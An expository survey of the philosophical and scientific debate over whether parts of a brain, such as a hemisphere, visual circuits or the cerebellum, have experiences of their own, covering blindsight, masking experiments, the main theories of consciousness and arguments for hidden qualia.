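# Whether parts of a brain have conscious experiences of their own

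## What it means for a part of a brain to be conscious

People normally assume that a human, or any other animal with a mind, is exactly one conscious individual. They also usually assume that no one feels most of what a brain does, such as steadying the eyes or adjusting the heartbeat. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, start from the first assumption and ask what evidence could overturn it. Some philosophers and scientists doubt one or both assumptions. They think a hemisphere, a region of cortex or some smaller circuit may have experiences of its own, alongside or instead of the whole person's.

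Schwitzgebel's *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* describes a driver who has taken the same route to work a thousand times and spends today's trip brooding over an unpleasant exchange with the head of department. The driver stops at the red light, keeps to the lane, and arrives with almost no memory of the journey. David Armstrong described a similar driver in 1968, in a passage quoted in Stoljar's *Armstrong’s Just-so story about Consciousness*. After many miles of steering, braking and changing gear in a state of automatism, Armstrong's driver "comes to". A questionnaire study presented at *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2006) found that this happens mostly to experienced drivers on roads they know. Mind wandering, which can be much milder, is frequent. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving*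 reports rates of 49 per cent for risky drivers and 36 per cent for safe ones during an hour in a simulator.

Something in the driver's brain registered the red light and moved a foot to the brake, but it is unclear whether anyone experienced seeing the light. The psychologist Julian Jaynes and the philosopher Daniel Dennett take a sparse view of experience, on which people experience only one or a few things at a time, so the driver may not have experienced the road at all. William James and John Searle take an abundant view, which allows that the driver saw the light dimly and then forgot it. Schwitzgebel thinks neither side has good evidence. The braking shows that visual information reached the muscles, which could happen without any experience. The missing memory also shows little, since people forget things they did experience. Introspection doesn't help, because attending to a sensation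 may create it, and we could then make the same mistake as a child who keeps opening the refrigerator and concludes that the light inside is always on.

Both views assume that if anyone saw the light, the driver did. If we drop that assumption, it is also possible that the circuits that processed the light experienced it while the driver did not. A *conscious subsystem* is a part of a brain that has experiences the reporting person cannot access. The drive is only a rough illustration, because the driver could have turned their attention to the road at any moment. Better candidates are circuits whose processing a person cannot attend to even with effort, such as those in the visual system that extract edges from the pattern of light on the retina.

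### Experience, access and unity

Block (1995) argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that the word "consciousness" covers several different things, and he distinguished two that are both needed here. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee and presumably nothing it is like to be a rock. No one has managed to define this notion in simpler terms, so Schwitzgebel explains it by examples. He says that thrills of emotion, deliberate mental images and sensations of things one is attending to are conscious, while immune responses, the growth of nerve fibres and early visual processing are not.

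Early visual processing, the last item on that list, is plainly not part of the driver's experience. It is disputed whether it is part of the experience of something else inside the driver's head, and a definition should not settle that in advance.

*Access* concerns what a system can do with the information it holds. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes Block's definition, on which a state is access conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. "Poised" means that the content need not be in use at the moment. An attentive driver can mention the red light, infer from it that the office is near, and brake on purpose, whether or not the driver does any of these things. Experience and access nearly always occur together in daily life, and researchers mostly learn about experience through access, by asking people what they saw or felt.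 This method doesn't work for conscious subsystems. Their experiences lie outside the person's access by definition, so the person would sincerely deny them whether or not they exist.

A person usually has more than one experience at a time. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, give the example of someone who looks at a book while feeling a pain. There is something it is like to see the book, something it is like to feel the pain, and something it is like to have both experiences together. Two experiences related in this way are *phenomenally unified*, meaning that a single larger experience includes both.

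Bayne and Chalmers contrast this with access unity, which two states have when a subject can report and reason about their contents together. Access unity can fail even when each content is available separately. They illustrate this with an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, then played a tone to indicate which row his subjects should report. They got 3.3 of the four letters right on average, whichever row he picked, but only about 4.5 of the twelve when he asked for the whole grid. The natural reading is that the subjects could access any one row but not all three together. Bayne and Chalmers admit that other readings are possible (perhaps the act of reporting destroys the rest of the information), but they see no reason to suppose that the experience of the grid was disunified.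 Since a person may experience two things together without being able to report them together, a failure of joint report is not enough to show that there are two separate minds.

### Subjects, persons and organisms

A *subject* is whatever has a set of experiences. This definition leaves open whether the subject is a person, a brain or part of a brain, while several related terms would settle that question too early. In the example, the organism is the driver's living body. The agent is whatever steers towards the office for a reason, which a machine might do without having any experiences. The person has a name and a job and lasts for decades, and the self is roughly what the driver thinks of as "I". All of these usually coincide with one subject. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, point out that the concepts don't require this, and that two subjects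 could share a body and coordinate so well that they operate as a single person.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson use "subject" in a deliberately thin sense, to mean a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing outside the bundle. Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily unified, which is true by definition if a subject is just a unified bundle. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) goes further and argues that every plausible definition of "subject" makes the thesis trivial. This isn't a problem for counting subjects, because how many unified bundles a given brain supports is still an open question that no definition can settle.

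Gottlieb and Fischer offer a way to count the subjects in a brain. They assume that every experience belongs to some subject, and that two simultaneous experiences belong to the same subject exactly when they are phenomenally unified. Suppose a brain hosts an experience of a red light and an experience of resentment at the same moment, and there is nothing it is like to have the two together. The two experiences must then belong to different subjects, so the brain hosts at least two. The reasoning is valid, but it applies only if both experiences occur. If the red light was never experienced, the argument gives no reason to posit a second subject.

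The rule also fails if unity can be partial, with experience A felt together with B, and B with C, but A not felt together with C. It would then put A and C in different subjects even though each shares a subject with B, which is a contradiction. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that partial unity is impossible and perhaps incoherent, but they do not claim to have proved it.

### The parts of the brain

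The brain has a left and a right hemisphere. A folded outer sheet, the cerebral cortex, covers each hemisphere, and different areas of it handle different functions, including vision, touch, speech and planning movement. The corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, is the main link between the hemispheres. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut it. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, lies beneath the hemispheres at the back of the head.

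*The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, puts the average number of neurons at 86 billion, 16 billion of them in the cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, thinks the familiar total is less certain than its popularity suggests and finds estimates from 61 to 99 billion. A region's volume is a poor guide to how many neurons it has. According to *The evolution of human-type consciousness*, the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, has about four fifths of the brain's volume but about a fifth of its neurons, while the cerebellum has an eighth of the volume and two thirds of the neurons. Anyone estimating the number of conscious parts from the number of neurons must therefore first decide how to treat the cerebellum's neurons.

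### What experience might depend on

Three philosophical terms come up in arguments about whether such parts are conscious. One thing *supervenes* on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The picture on a television screen supervenes on the pixels, because the picture can't change unless at least one pixel does. If experience supervenes on the state of the brain, two people whose brains are in identical states must have the same experiences. This leaves open how much of the brain matters to any one experience. If a hemisphere has experiences, they might supervene only on events inside that hemisphere, or also on whatever the hemisphere is connected to.

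An *intrinsic property* is one that a thing has regardless of what surrounds it or what it is attached to. A brick has the same mass in a field as in a wall, but it bears a load only in the wall, so its mass is intrinsic and its being load-bearing is not. Gottlieb and Fischer rely on the principle that if one thing is sufficient for experience, so is any intrinsic duplicate of it. The duplicate need not be a subject in its own right, since it might instead be part of a larger subject and be sufficient for that subject's experience.

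*Functionalism* is the view that causal roles define mental states, regardless of what material fills the roles. On a simple version, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn tends to cause wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. A small circuit could therefore be conscious if it had the right organisation, but having as many neurons as a fly would not by itself give a cluster of neurons that organisation. A causal role also depends partly on connections to other things, so a functionalist can doubt that consciousness is intrinsic to a part of a brain in the way that mass is intrinsic to a brick.

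If the material does not matter, a computer could fill the roles too, for instance by running a *whole brain emulation*, a model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour from the workings of its parts. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes scanning a brain, decoding its circuitry and generating a program that corresponds one-to-one to the brain's functions, with a real or virtual body for it to control. This remains remote for humans. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole adult fruit fly brains, but no method yet records the individual spikes of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation need only match a brain's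 outputs, whereas an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of detail. For example, the 2025 report counts a language model trained on a person's diary as a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent something, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A simulation therefore need not contain anything that corresponds to a hemisphere or a visual area, whereas an emulation reproduces the workings of such parts at its chosen level of detail.

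### The argument and the four answers

Much of the debate about conscious parts turns on a short argument:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they worked in isolation.
2. Whatever would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as a part of something larger.

So some parts of a brain are conscious.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is most plausible for a hemisphere, since people who lose one can remain conscious, and less plausible for smaller parts. Premise 2 is attractive to anyone who thinks that being conscious is an intrinsic property. But that view alone does not establish the premise, because a hemisphere in an intact brain constantly receives signals from the other one, and its internal activity may differ from what it would be alone.

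The conclusion also does not imply that the brain contains anyone besides the person. If the person's own experience arises entirely in the cortex, then a part of the brain is conscious, but only the person is having experiences. To show that a subsystem is conscious in its own right, one must further show that its experiences are not simply the person's.

There are four main answers to what in a brain is conscious. The conventional answer is that only the whole brain is. Its defenders have to reject at least one premise, and they can reject different premises for different parts. They might deny premise 1 for a small circuit, saying it would feel nothing even on its own, and deny premise 2 for a hemisphere, saying it would be conscious alone but not as part of a larger conscious brain. Denying premise 2 this way relies on *maximality*, the claim that large parts of a conscious thing are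 not themselves conscious, because they are parts of it. Some theories of consciousness include a similar *anti-nesting principle*, under which no conscious system can contain another.

Another possible view is that parts of a brain are conscious but the whole brain, or the whole animal, has no experience in its own right. This view is compatible with both premises. Everyday statements such as "she is in pain" could still be true in a derivative way. Gottlieb and Fischer compare this to Michelangelo's *David*, which is over six feet tall only because the block of marble that constitutes it is. In the same way, an animal might have a pain only because it contains something that has the pain. The two-premise argument does not establish this view, because it implies nothing about whether the whole is conscious. A defender needs a separate reason to deny that the larger system has experience.

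Others accept the argument but keep the common-sense view that the whole person is conscious, so they hold that both the parts and the whole are conscious. They must deny maximality, every anti-nesting principle, and the rule that each brain has only one subject. They also need to say which parts are conscious, and whether two parts that share most of their neurons count as two subjects.

The remaining answer is that there may be no definite number of conscious subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reach it by considering what experience consists in according to theories of consciousness. On global workspace theories, for example, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other systems, and they ask whether reaching 85 per cent of those systems would be enough. They think it implausible that a process which comes in degrees should always produce subjects in whole numbers,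 and they deny that every system must either definitely be a subject or definitely not be one. If they are right, premise 1 of the two-premise argument could be clearly true of a hemisphere and clearly false of a single neuron, with no fact of the matter for many of the circuits in between. Gottlieb and Fischer instead assume that there is always an objective answer to how many conscious subjects an animal has.

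## The case that most brain activity is felt by no one

Much of the support for the conventional view, that only the whole brain is conscious, comes from people who respond to things they say they did not see. If a brain can locate a light or recognise a word while the person feels nothing, the processing does not seem to require experience. There is then no obvious reason to think that a part of the brain felt something instead.

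### Responding to what one denies seeing

Most visual information enters the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Damage to V1 on one side typically leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Some of these patients can still respond correctly to objects in the blind area when an experimenter encourages them to guess, an ability called *blindsight*. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may be the first experiments on it, by Weiskrantz and colleagues with a patient called DB. They flashed a light in DB's blind area and asked him to look towards where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but his finger-pointing matched it very clearly. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance, and did better with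 larger figures. Another patient, with damage to V1 in both hemispheres, walked down a hallway around obstacles he reported being unable to see, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018).

Blindsight does not seem to be faint sight that these patients are too cautious to report. Signal detection theory separates caution from sensitivity, which is how well a person's visual system distinguishes a stimulus from noise. Caution affects the answer to "Was anything there?" much more than it affects a forced choice between two options. If caution explained blindsight, patients should show the same sensitivity in both tasks once researchers correct for it. *The nature of blindsight* reports that they show more in the forced choice. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same in two macaques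 with V1 damage on one side. The difference did not appear when they showed the monkeys barely visible stimuli in the normal half of the visual field, so vision in the affected half was not simply working like dim ordinary sight.

Other results favour the faint-sight explanation. When researchers let one blindsight patient choose among four answers, from "no experience" to "clear experience", the patient did no better than chance on the trials the patient rated "no experience". *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* describes a patient, ST, whose accuracy about motion closely followed his awareness of it, and attributes earlier findings to how experimenters questioned patients. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes a patient, SL, who judged whether a bar was moving up or down. She got 47.4 per cent right when she reported seeing nothing, which is no better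 than chance. However, she got only 50.6 per cent right when she reported a brief glimpse, so her results on this task do not show that accuracy rises with awareness. The evidence for blindsight without any experience is therefore respectable but contested, and it comes from a small number of people with brain damage.

Masking produces a similar effect in healthy people. The experimenter flashes a target, such as a word, then quickly shows a second image. People usually fail to see the target unless the interval exceeds about 50 milliseconds, according to Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* recounts that the brain can still process the meaning of a target the person cannot report, and even prepare a movement. According to the same article, signals from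 a masked target still sweep forward from the visual areas, in some studies as far as the front of the brain, but the mask weakens or cuts off the activity that would normally follow. The brain can thus start processing a word in much the same way whether or not the person goes on to report it.

Masked targets can also affect behaviour. In a priming experiment, a briefly shown prime makes people quicker to respond to the next stimulus if both call for the same response. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, found that primes participants rated as invisible had this effect only when responses were fast, whereas primes they saw had it at all response speeds. If participants had seen the "invisible" primes and under-reported them, the two patterns should have been alike.

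Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, reached the opposite conclusion. They showed people a masked target in one interval and a blank in the other, then compared how accurately people judged the target with how confident they were. People who perceived the target unconsciously should have judged it accurately while feeling no more confident than they did about a blank. Peters and Lau found no such cases. Other laboratories have also failed to find unconscious effects in many experiments. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* points out that nobody knows whether these experiments reached the limits of unconscious processing or used stimuli that were too weak.

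The conventional view does not depend on this dispute, because simpler cases that are easier to accept also support it. Kozuch, in *The received method for ruling out brain areas from being NCC*, describes an experiment in which gratings so fine that they looked like a uniform field still produced aftereffects that depended on which way the lines ran. In another experiment, activity in V1 tracked a rapid flicker between colours while people saw one steady colour. The brain registered the lines and the flicker without the person experiencing either, and no one claims to have seen them even faintly.

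### How three theories draw the line

Several scientific theories try to explain why only some of the brain's processing is conscious. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed one of them, the *global neuronal workspace theory*, from an earlier proposal by Bernard Baars. Neurons with long connections join the brain's systems for perception, memory, evaluation, attention and movement. When neurons carrying a piece of information stay active and set off activity back and forth among these systems, all the systems can use the information. It is then in the workspace, and according to the theory, being conscious is the same thing as being in the workspace.

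Dehaene divides information outside the workspace into two groups. *Subliminal* information is inaccessible, usually because the signal is too weak. *Preconscious* information is accessible but has not entered the workspace. On this theory, if the red light remained preconscious, the brooding driver from the previous section did not experience it, though he would have if he had turned his attention to it. Only a small part of what the brain is processing at any moment enters the workspace, and nobody experiences the rest.

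According to *higher-order theories*, a visual state is conscious when the person also represents themselves as being in it. The reasoning is that it would be odd to call a state conscious if the person were in no way aware of being in it. Higher-order theorists often place this extra representation in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The driver's visual system may therefore have represented the light in full detail, but he experienced the light only if he also represented himself as seeing it. Most of the brain's states are never represented in this way, so on this view they are unconscious, however complicated they are.

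Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing theory* puts the line earlier. Lamme divides the processing of a visual stimulus into four stages:

1. Visual areas process the signal locally as it moves forward.
2. The signal travels further forward, to areas where it can influence action.
3. Later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, which sets up local loops.
4. The loops spread widely through the brain, as they do when information enters the global workspace.

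Workspace theorists hold that experience requires the fourth stage, but Lamme thinks it begins at the third. On his view, the driver saw the red light if it set off loops in his visual cortex, even if the rest of his brain never used the information. Lamme agrees that a purely forward sweep, which a mask seems to leave intact, is unconscious. But he allows experiences that a person cannot report. On his theory, a great deal of processing is unfelt, but not everything outside the person's access, so it supports the conventional view less firmly than the other two theories do.

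### The 2025 adversarial test

Supporters of different theories have usually tested them separately, each with their own methods. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a joint test by the Cogitate consortium, which brought together leading proponents of two theories and researchers committed to neither. The two were the workspace theory and integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's capacity to influence itself as an irreducible whole. The proponents agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

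The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for a few specified targets. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

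The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since the person's experience changes both times. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when pictures appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts. The same method did detect such pairs in visual areas. Researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object, but not which face or object it was, and they could tell little or nothing about which way a face was turned. Participants plainly saw these details, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts what people experience, it does not seem to broadcast all of it.

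Integrated information theorists had predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony. This failure counts slightly less against the theory, because just 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. As the theory also predicted, some electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture lasted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for further tests in animals.

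The experiment weakens specific claims about where and when the brain produces experience. It does not refute the general idea of a workspace, because Ferrante and colleagues tested proposals about particular brain regions, and a theorist could place the workspace in other regions. The results also weaken higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. They provide little direct evidence about unfelt processing, because participants could see every picture clearly. Anyone who uses these theories to argue that a particular circuit feels nothing is therefore relying on an unsettled account of conscious experience.

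### From "not reported" to "not experienced"

Suppose we set aside the doubts about blindsight and masking and grant that people sometimes respond to a stimulus they sincerely deny seeing. The conventional view then relies on an argument like this:

1. The person's brain processed the stimulus.
2. The person sincerely denies having experienced it.
3. So the person did not experience it.
4. If the person did not experience it, nothing in the person's brain did.

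So the brain processed the stimulus and nothing experienced it.

The step from 2 to 3 is open to dispute because a person may have an experience without being able to access it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted passes of a ball while someone in a gorilla costume walked across the scene, and half of them did not report the gorilla. Many researchers conclude that people do not experience what they do not attend to. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people must attend to something to report it, so distracted viewers would have failed to report the gorilla whether or not they experienced it.

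Premise 4 matters more for conscious subsystems, but no experiment of this kind supports it. The experimenter questions the person, and the answer is evidence only about that person's own experience.

Kozuch describes a similar problem. Researchers who want to show that a brain area contributes nothing to experience look for cases in which its content differs from what people report. If the two differ every time, the researchers conclude that the area's content is unconscious. But we would expect the same result if the content were simply inaccessible, because people would then deny experiencing it whether or not it was conscious.

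Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If nothing in a circuit can influence what a person says about their experience, the person is equally likely to deny feeling the circuit's activity whether or not the circuit itself feels something. Someone who began by giving the circuit a 1 per cent chance of being conscious should therefore still give it 1 per cent after a thousand denials.

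Kozuch's argument applies to content that never reaches report, so it does not make all denials worthless. For example, failing to report a masked word is some evidence that the person did not experience it, because the same person would readily report the word if the mask came a little later. This evidence supports step 3 rather than premise 4.

Kozuch also considers whether an experience must at least be accessible, even if no one accesses it. He imagines a visual area with a conscious content that the person could report but doesn't. Someone then cuts the idle connections that would have allowed the report, but activity in the area continues unchanged. If experience requires accessibility, the experience must stop when the connections are cut. Kozuch finds it more plausible that the experience continues, though he admits that the example doesn't prove this. A workspace theorist could accept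 the example and still say that there was no experience before the cut either, since the content had not entered the workspace.

### What a defender can reply

The simplest reply is that we should not posit experiences we have no evidence for. The brain's wiring already explains how DB pointed at the light, and adding an experience in some part of his visual system would predict nothing new. Kozuch accepts a similar principle from Huxley, that we should treat what doesn't appear as if it doesn't exist, and uses it to dismiss the idea of a conscious spinal cord. He thinks V1 is different because it belongs to the cerebral cortex, and we know that some parts of the cortex produce experience. This is weak evidence, since parts of the cortex differ greatly in what they do. It is less clear what the principle implies for a structure such as the cerebellum. Parsimony is a good reason to start with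 a low probability that any particular circuit is conscious. How low depends on what else one believes, because a simple law linking experience to a type of brain activity might cover many circuits.

Defenders can also point to how much the brain does unconsciously. Gottlieb, in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that people routinely underestimate this. For example, a leg may still withdraw from a painful stimulus after an injury has completely severed the spinal cord above it, even though the patient feels nothing there. The patient DF, whose brain damage left her unable to report the shapes of objects or the orientation of a line, could still put an object through a slot at the correct angle. Clever or purposeful behaviour is thus a poor sign of consciousness, and the complicated things a circuit does aren't enough to show that it is conscious.

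This reply works well against a bad argument for conscious subsystems, but it is circular as an argument that there are none. We classify the leg's withdrawal as unconscious because the patient doesn't feel it, and DF's aim as unconscious because she denies seeing the slot's angle. But the dispute is about whether something else in the nervous system felt anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another reading of DF, on which the vision that guides her hand is conscious but unavailable to the processes that produce her reports. Few researchers would accept this reading, but it is consistent with her performance on the slot task.

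Another reply is that we should presume one subject per organism until we have good evidence of more. Gottlieb adopts this presumption when asking whether an octopus might contain up to nine subjects, one for the central brain and one for each arm. An amputated arm will flinch from a pin, but Gottlieb finds no evidence that arms have experiences of their own and gives only a 2.5 per cent probability that octopuses normally house multiple subjects whose welfare matters. The presumption makes some sense because we know from ordinary life of one subject per human and have to infer any others.

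However, a presumption only tells us what to believe before we have evidence. It is also weaker if we wouldn't expect to find evidence of extra subjects even if they existed. We could not expect conscious subsystems to report their experiences, but Gottlieb mentions other signs, including some forms of learning that researchers associate with consciousness in animals. These are worth looking for in octopus arms or brain circuits. But researchers chose them partly because of their relation to consciousness in whole organisms, and a circuit might have some experience without being able to learn in those ways.

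### Correlates and explanations

A theory of consciousness could supply the missing premise if it explained what experience is and showed that most circuits lack it. Much of the evidence for current theories only identifies *neural correlates of consciousness*, which the philosopher David Chalmers defines as minimal neural systems whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for particular states of consciousness. Scientists find these correlates largely by comparing brain activity when people report an experience with activity when they don't. An *explanation* of consciousness would also show why that activity produces experience, or what experience consists in.

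The difference matters because many things accompany an experience without producing it. The brain needs oxygen when someone sees a face, and seeing the face may remind them of a name, but neither the oxygen nor the memory is the experience of seeing it. Similarly, widespread brain activity when people report seeing something might be the basis of their experience, or it might be what allows them to report it. When Lau and Passingham arranged for people to perform equally well with and without awareness, they did not clearly observe this widespread activity, possibly because their method was not sensitive enough.

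Some researchers try to avoid relying on reports by measuring reflexes. If each eye views a pattern moving in a different direction, people see the two directions alternately, and their eyes involuntarily follow whichever one they are seeing. Researchers can infer what a person is seeing without asking. But they know what the eye movements mean only because people first reported their experiences, and they must check the reflex against reports again in each new setting. They cannot make that check for a part of the brain that has never reported anything.

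Even if workspace theorists are right that, in people who can report, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, a circuit outside the broadcast might still feel something. The finding is about which contents the person experiences, not about what the circuit might experience. Arguments for conscious subsystems have the same limit. A small circuit might contain recurrent loops, or broadcast information to its own components like a local workspace. These features resemble ones that accompany reported experience in people, but they don't show that the circuit is conscious.

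Someone could reply that recurrent processing or global broadcasting is experience, wherever it occurs. That claim would apply to parts of the brain that cannot report, but the correlations alone don't establish it. Lamme argues for the recurrent processing version because the local loops of his third stage resemble the widespread loops of the fourth, which his opponents accept as conscious. Workspace theorists answer that local loops may be necessary for experience but not enough, and comparing people's reports cannot settle who is right.

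Kozuch suggests an indirect test. Researchers would first study brain areas whose contents people can sometimes report, and look for a property that is present whenever there is experience and absent whenever there is not. They could then check whether inaccessible areas such as V1 have it. This would require separating the property that makes a content conscious from the one that makes it reportable. Kozuch is optimistic that researchers can eventually do this, though he expects it to take some time. The evidence would also come only from the accessible parts of the brain, which may be few.

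## Experiences that the person cannot detect

In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller argues that people probably have experiences they could not notice however hard they tried. These differ from experiences that go unnoticed only because a person's attention is elsewhere. *Qualia* are felt qualities, such as the redness of a tomato or the painfulness of a stubbed toe. A person's qualia are *hidden* if introspection does not dispose the person to form or change any beliefs about them. A hidden ache could be as vivid as any other ache, and the person would still sincerely say that nothing hurt.

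Shiller assumes that a mental state is conscious exactly when it has a felt quality, and that felt qualities neither consist in nor depend on people's beliefs about their own experiences. He takes feeling cold, for example, not to be even partly a matter of believing that one feels cold. Many people find both assumptions natural, but each has opponents. Dennett denies that anything fits our idea of felt qualities. Higher-order theorists, who think a state is conscious only if the person represents themselves as being in it, deny that feeling is independent of such representations.

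### Four arguments that hidden qualia are possible

People mostly learn about their qualia through introspection, so the examples they know of would all be introspectible even if they also had qualia they couldn't introspect. These examples are therefore weak evidence that people can introspect all of their qualia.

Shiller's first argument is based on the idea that qualia can be hidden to different degrees. Someone absorbed in a lecture may not notice the hum of the air conditioning, though they could if they attended to it. If they hear the hum anyway, that experience is partly hidden. Other qualia may take more effort to notice, and completely hidden qualia would be at the end of the scale. He thinks it would be arbitrary to allow qualia to be hidden up to some point on this scale but no further.

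In a related argument, Shiller concludes that a quale (the singular of "qualia") need not affect a person's beliefs at all. Someone looking at a rose might come to believe that they are experiencing rose-red, or red, or just some colour, and they might be certain of it or have only an inkling. Any minimum level of detail or confidence required of such beliefs would be arbitrary, so Shiller infers that there is no minimum.

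Both arguments need more support for their last step. A line can be as short as we like, but it must have some length, and that requirement is not arbitrary. Similarly, someone could say that a quale must be able to affect belief, however slight the effect and however much effort it takes. They would still need to explain why a barely possible effect on belief should determine whether something is felt.

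The argument from animals avoids this problem. Many animals probably cannot form beliefs about their own experiences, because they lack the concepts or the right brain organisation. If a chicken feels pain without being able to form beliefs about it, its pain is hidden, so hidden qualia are possible. This should persuade anyone who already thinks that chickens feel pain. A higher-order theorist can deny that they do, or say that they represent their pain in some way simpler than a belief. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller* (2017) discusses a drawback of denying that chickens feel pain. The ability to introspect seems quite sophisticated, so if experience requires it, very few species may have any experiences.

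The last argument relies on Hume's dictum, the principle that distinct things have no metaphysically necessary connections to each other when we classify them by what they are like in themselves. If a quale and a belief about it are distinct, either could exist without the other. What a belief is about may depend partly on the outside world, but Shiller only needs the belief to have some component distinct from the quale. The conclusion is only that this separation is metaphysically possible, so a law of nature could still ensure that every experience in an actual human brain is open to introspection.

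### Two arguments that we have some

Shiller also argues that hidden qualia are probable, not just possible. He compares introspection with vision. Human eyes cannot detect ultraviolet light or make out small objects far away, partly because our ancestors managed without those abilities. Introspection also needs brain machinery, which presumably uses resources, so we should expect evolution to have given us only as much of it as was useful. An introspective faculty that detected every quale would be exceptional, and we have no particular reason to think that ours does.

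One could object that all our qualia are worth knowing about. Shiller replies that many animals seem to get by without knowing about theirs. One could also object that whatever lets us introspect some of our qualia lets us introspect the rest. But if qualia arise in different ways in different parts of the brain, introspecting all of them would have required many separate adaptations.

That "if" is the weakest part of the argument. We know that our eyes miss ultraviolet light because we can detect it in other ways, but we can detect qualia only through introspection. If experience arises only in processes that already supply introspection and report, as workspace theorists think, introspection could detect every experience without being remarkable.

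Shiller's other argument is that there are several kinds of hidden qualia we might have, and that we probably have at least one of them. He describes five:

- *Remote qualia* would arise outside the cortex, in regions with few connections to the areas that handle introspection.
- *Duplicate qualia* would arise because the two hemispheres process much of the same sensory information. A person might have pairs of nearly identical experiences without being able to tell that there were two.
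- *Qualia static* would come from the random firing of neurons that also produce ordinary experience, much as interference makes a radio crackle. Noticing it would only be a distraction.
- *Sleep qualia* would occur in the deepest stages of sleep, when neurons stay active but memory, and perhaps introspection, work badly.
- *Constant qualia* would always be present. Chalmers describes a sense of self that is like a background hum, and there may be others that we cannot detect. Since they never change, noticing them would never give anyone a new reason to act.

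As an illustration, if each of the five kinds had a 10 per cent chance of existing, independently of the others, the chance that none exists would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one exists would be about 41 per cent.

Shiller states that the calculation requires independence. He gives separate reasons to take each kind seriously, but that does not make them statistically independent, because one fact about consciousness could rule out all five. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that brain activity must be open to introspection to be felt, in which case none of the five exists. Suppose also that, if introspection is not required, each kind has a 50 per cent chance of existing, independently of the others. Each kind still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one exists falls to about 19 per cent. If either all five exist or none do, it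 is only 10 per cent.

The chance of having at least one kind cannot fall below the chance of having the most likely kind. The starting probabilities matter at least as much as whether the kinds are independent. Someone who gives each kind a 1 per cent chance gets a total of just under 5 per cent even if the kinds are independent. Shiller says only that each probability should be "not too small".

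### The cerebellum

The cerebellum is the main candidate for remote qualia. Shiller says it contains about half of the brain's neurons, while Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, put the figure at 69 billion of 86 billion, or four fifths. The cerebellum uses information about balance, muscle tension and limb position to help guide movement. Shiller thinks it is at least as complex as the brain of a simple vertebrate, and he concludes that the case for experience in the cerebellum is about as strong as the case for experience in such an animal.

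This comparison relies partly on the cerebellum working like the cerebral cortex. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) emphasise how different the two are. The cerebellar cortex has three layers instead of six, and its main output comes from Purkinje cells, which exist nowhere else and inhibit other neurons instead of exciting them. They warn that assumptions about the cerebral cortex may not hold for the cerebellum.

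Fiez and Stoodley also describe two-way communication between the cerebellum and the cortical networks for language and other kinds of thinking. This greatly weakens Shiller's reason for expecting cerebellar qualia to be hidden, which is that the cerebellum has few links to the brain's cognitive centres. The links could still carry nothing that a person can introspect.

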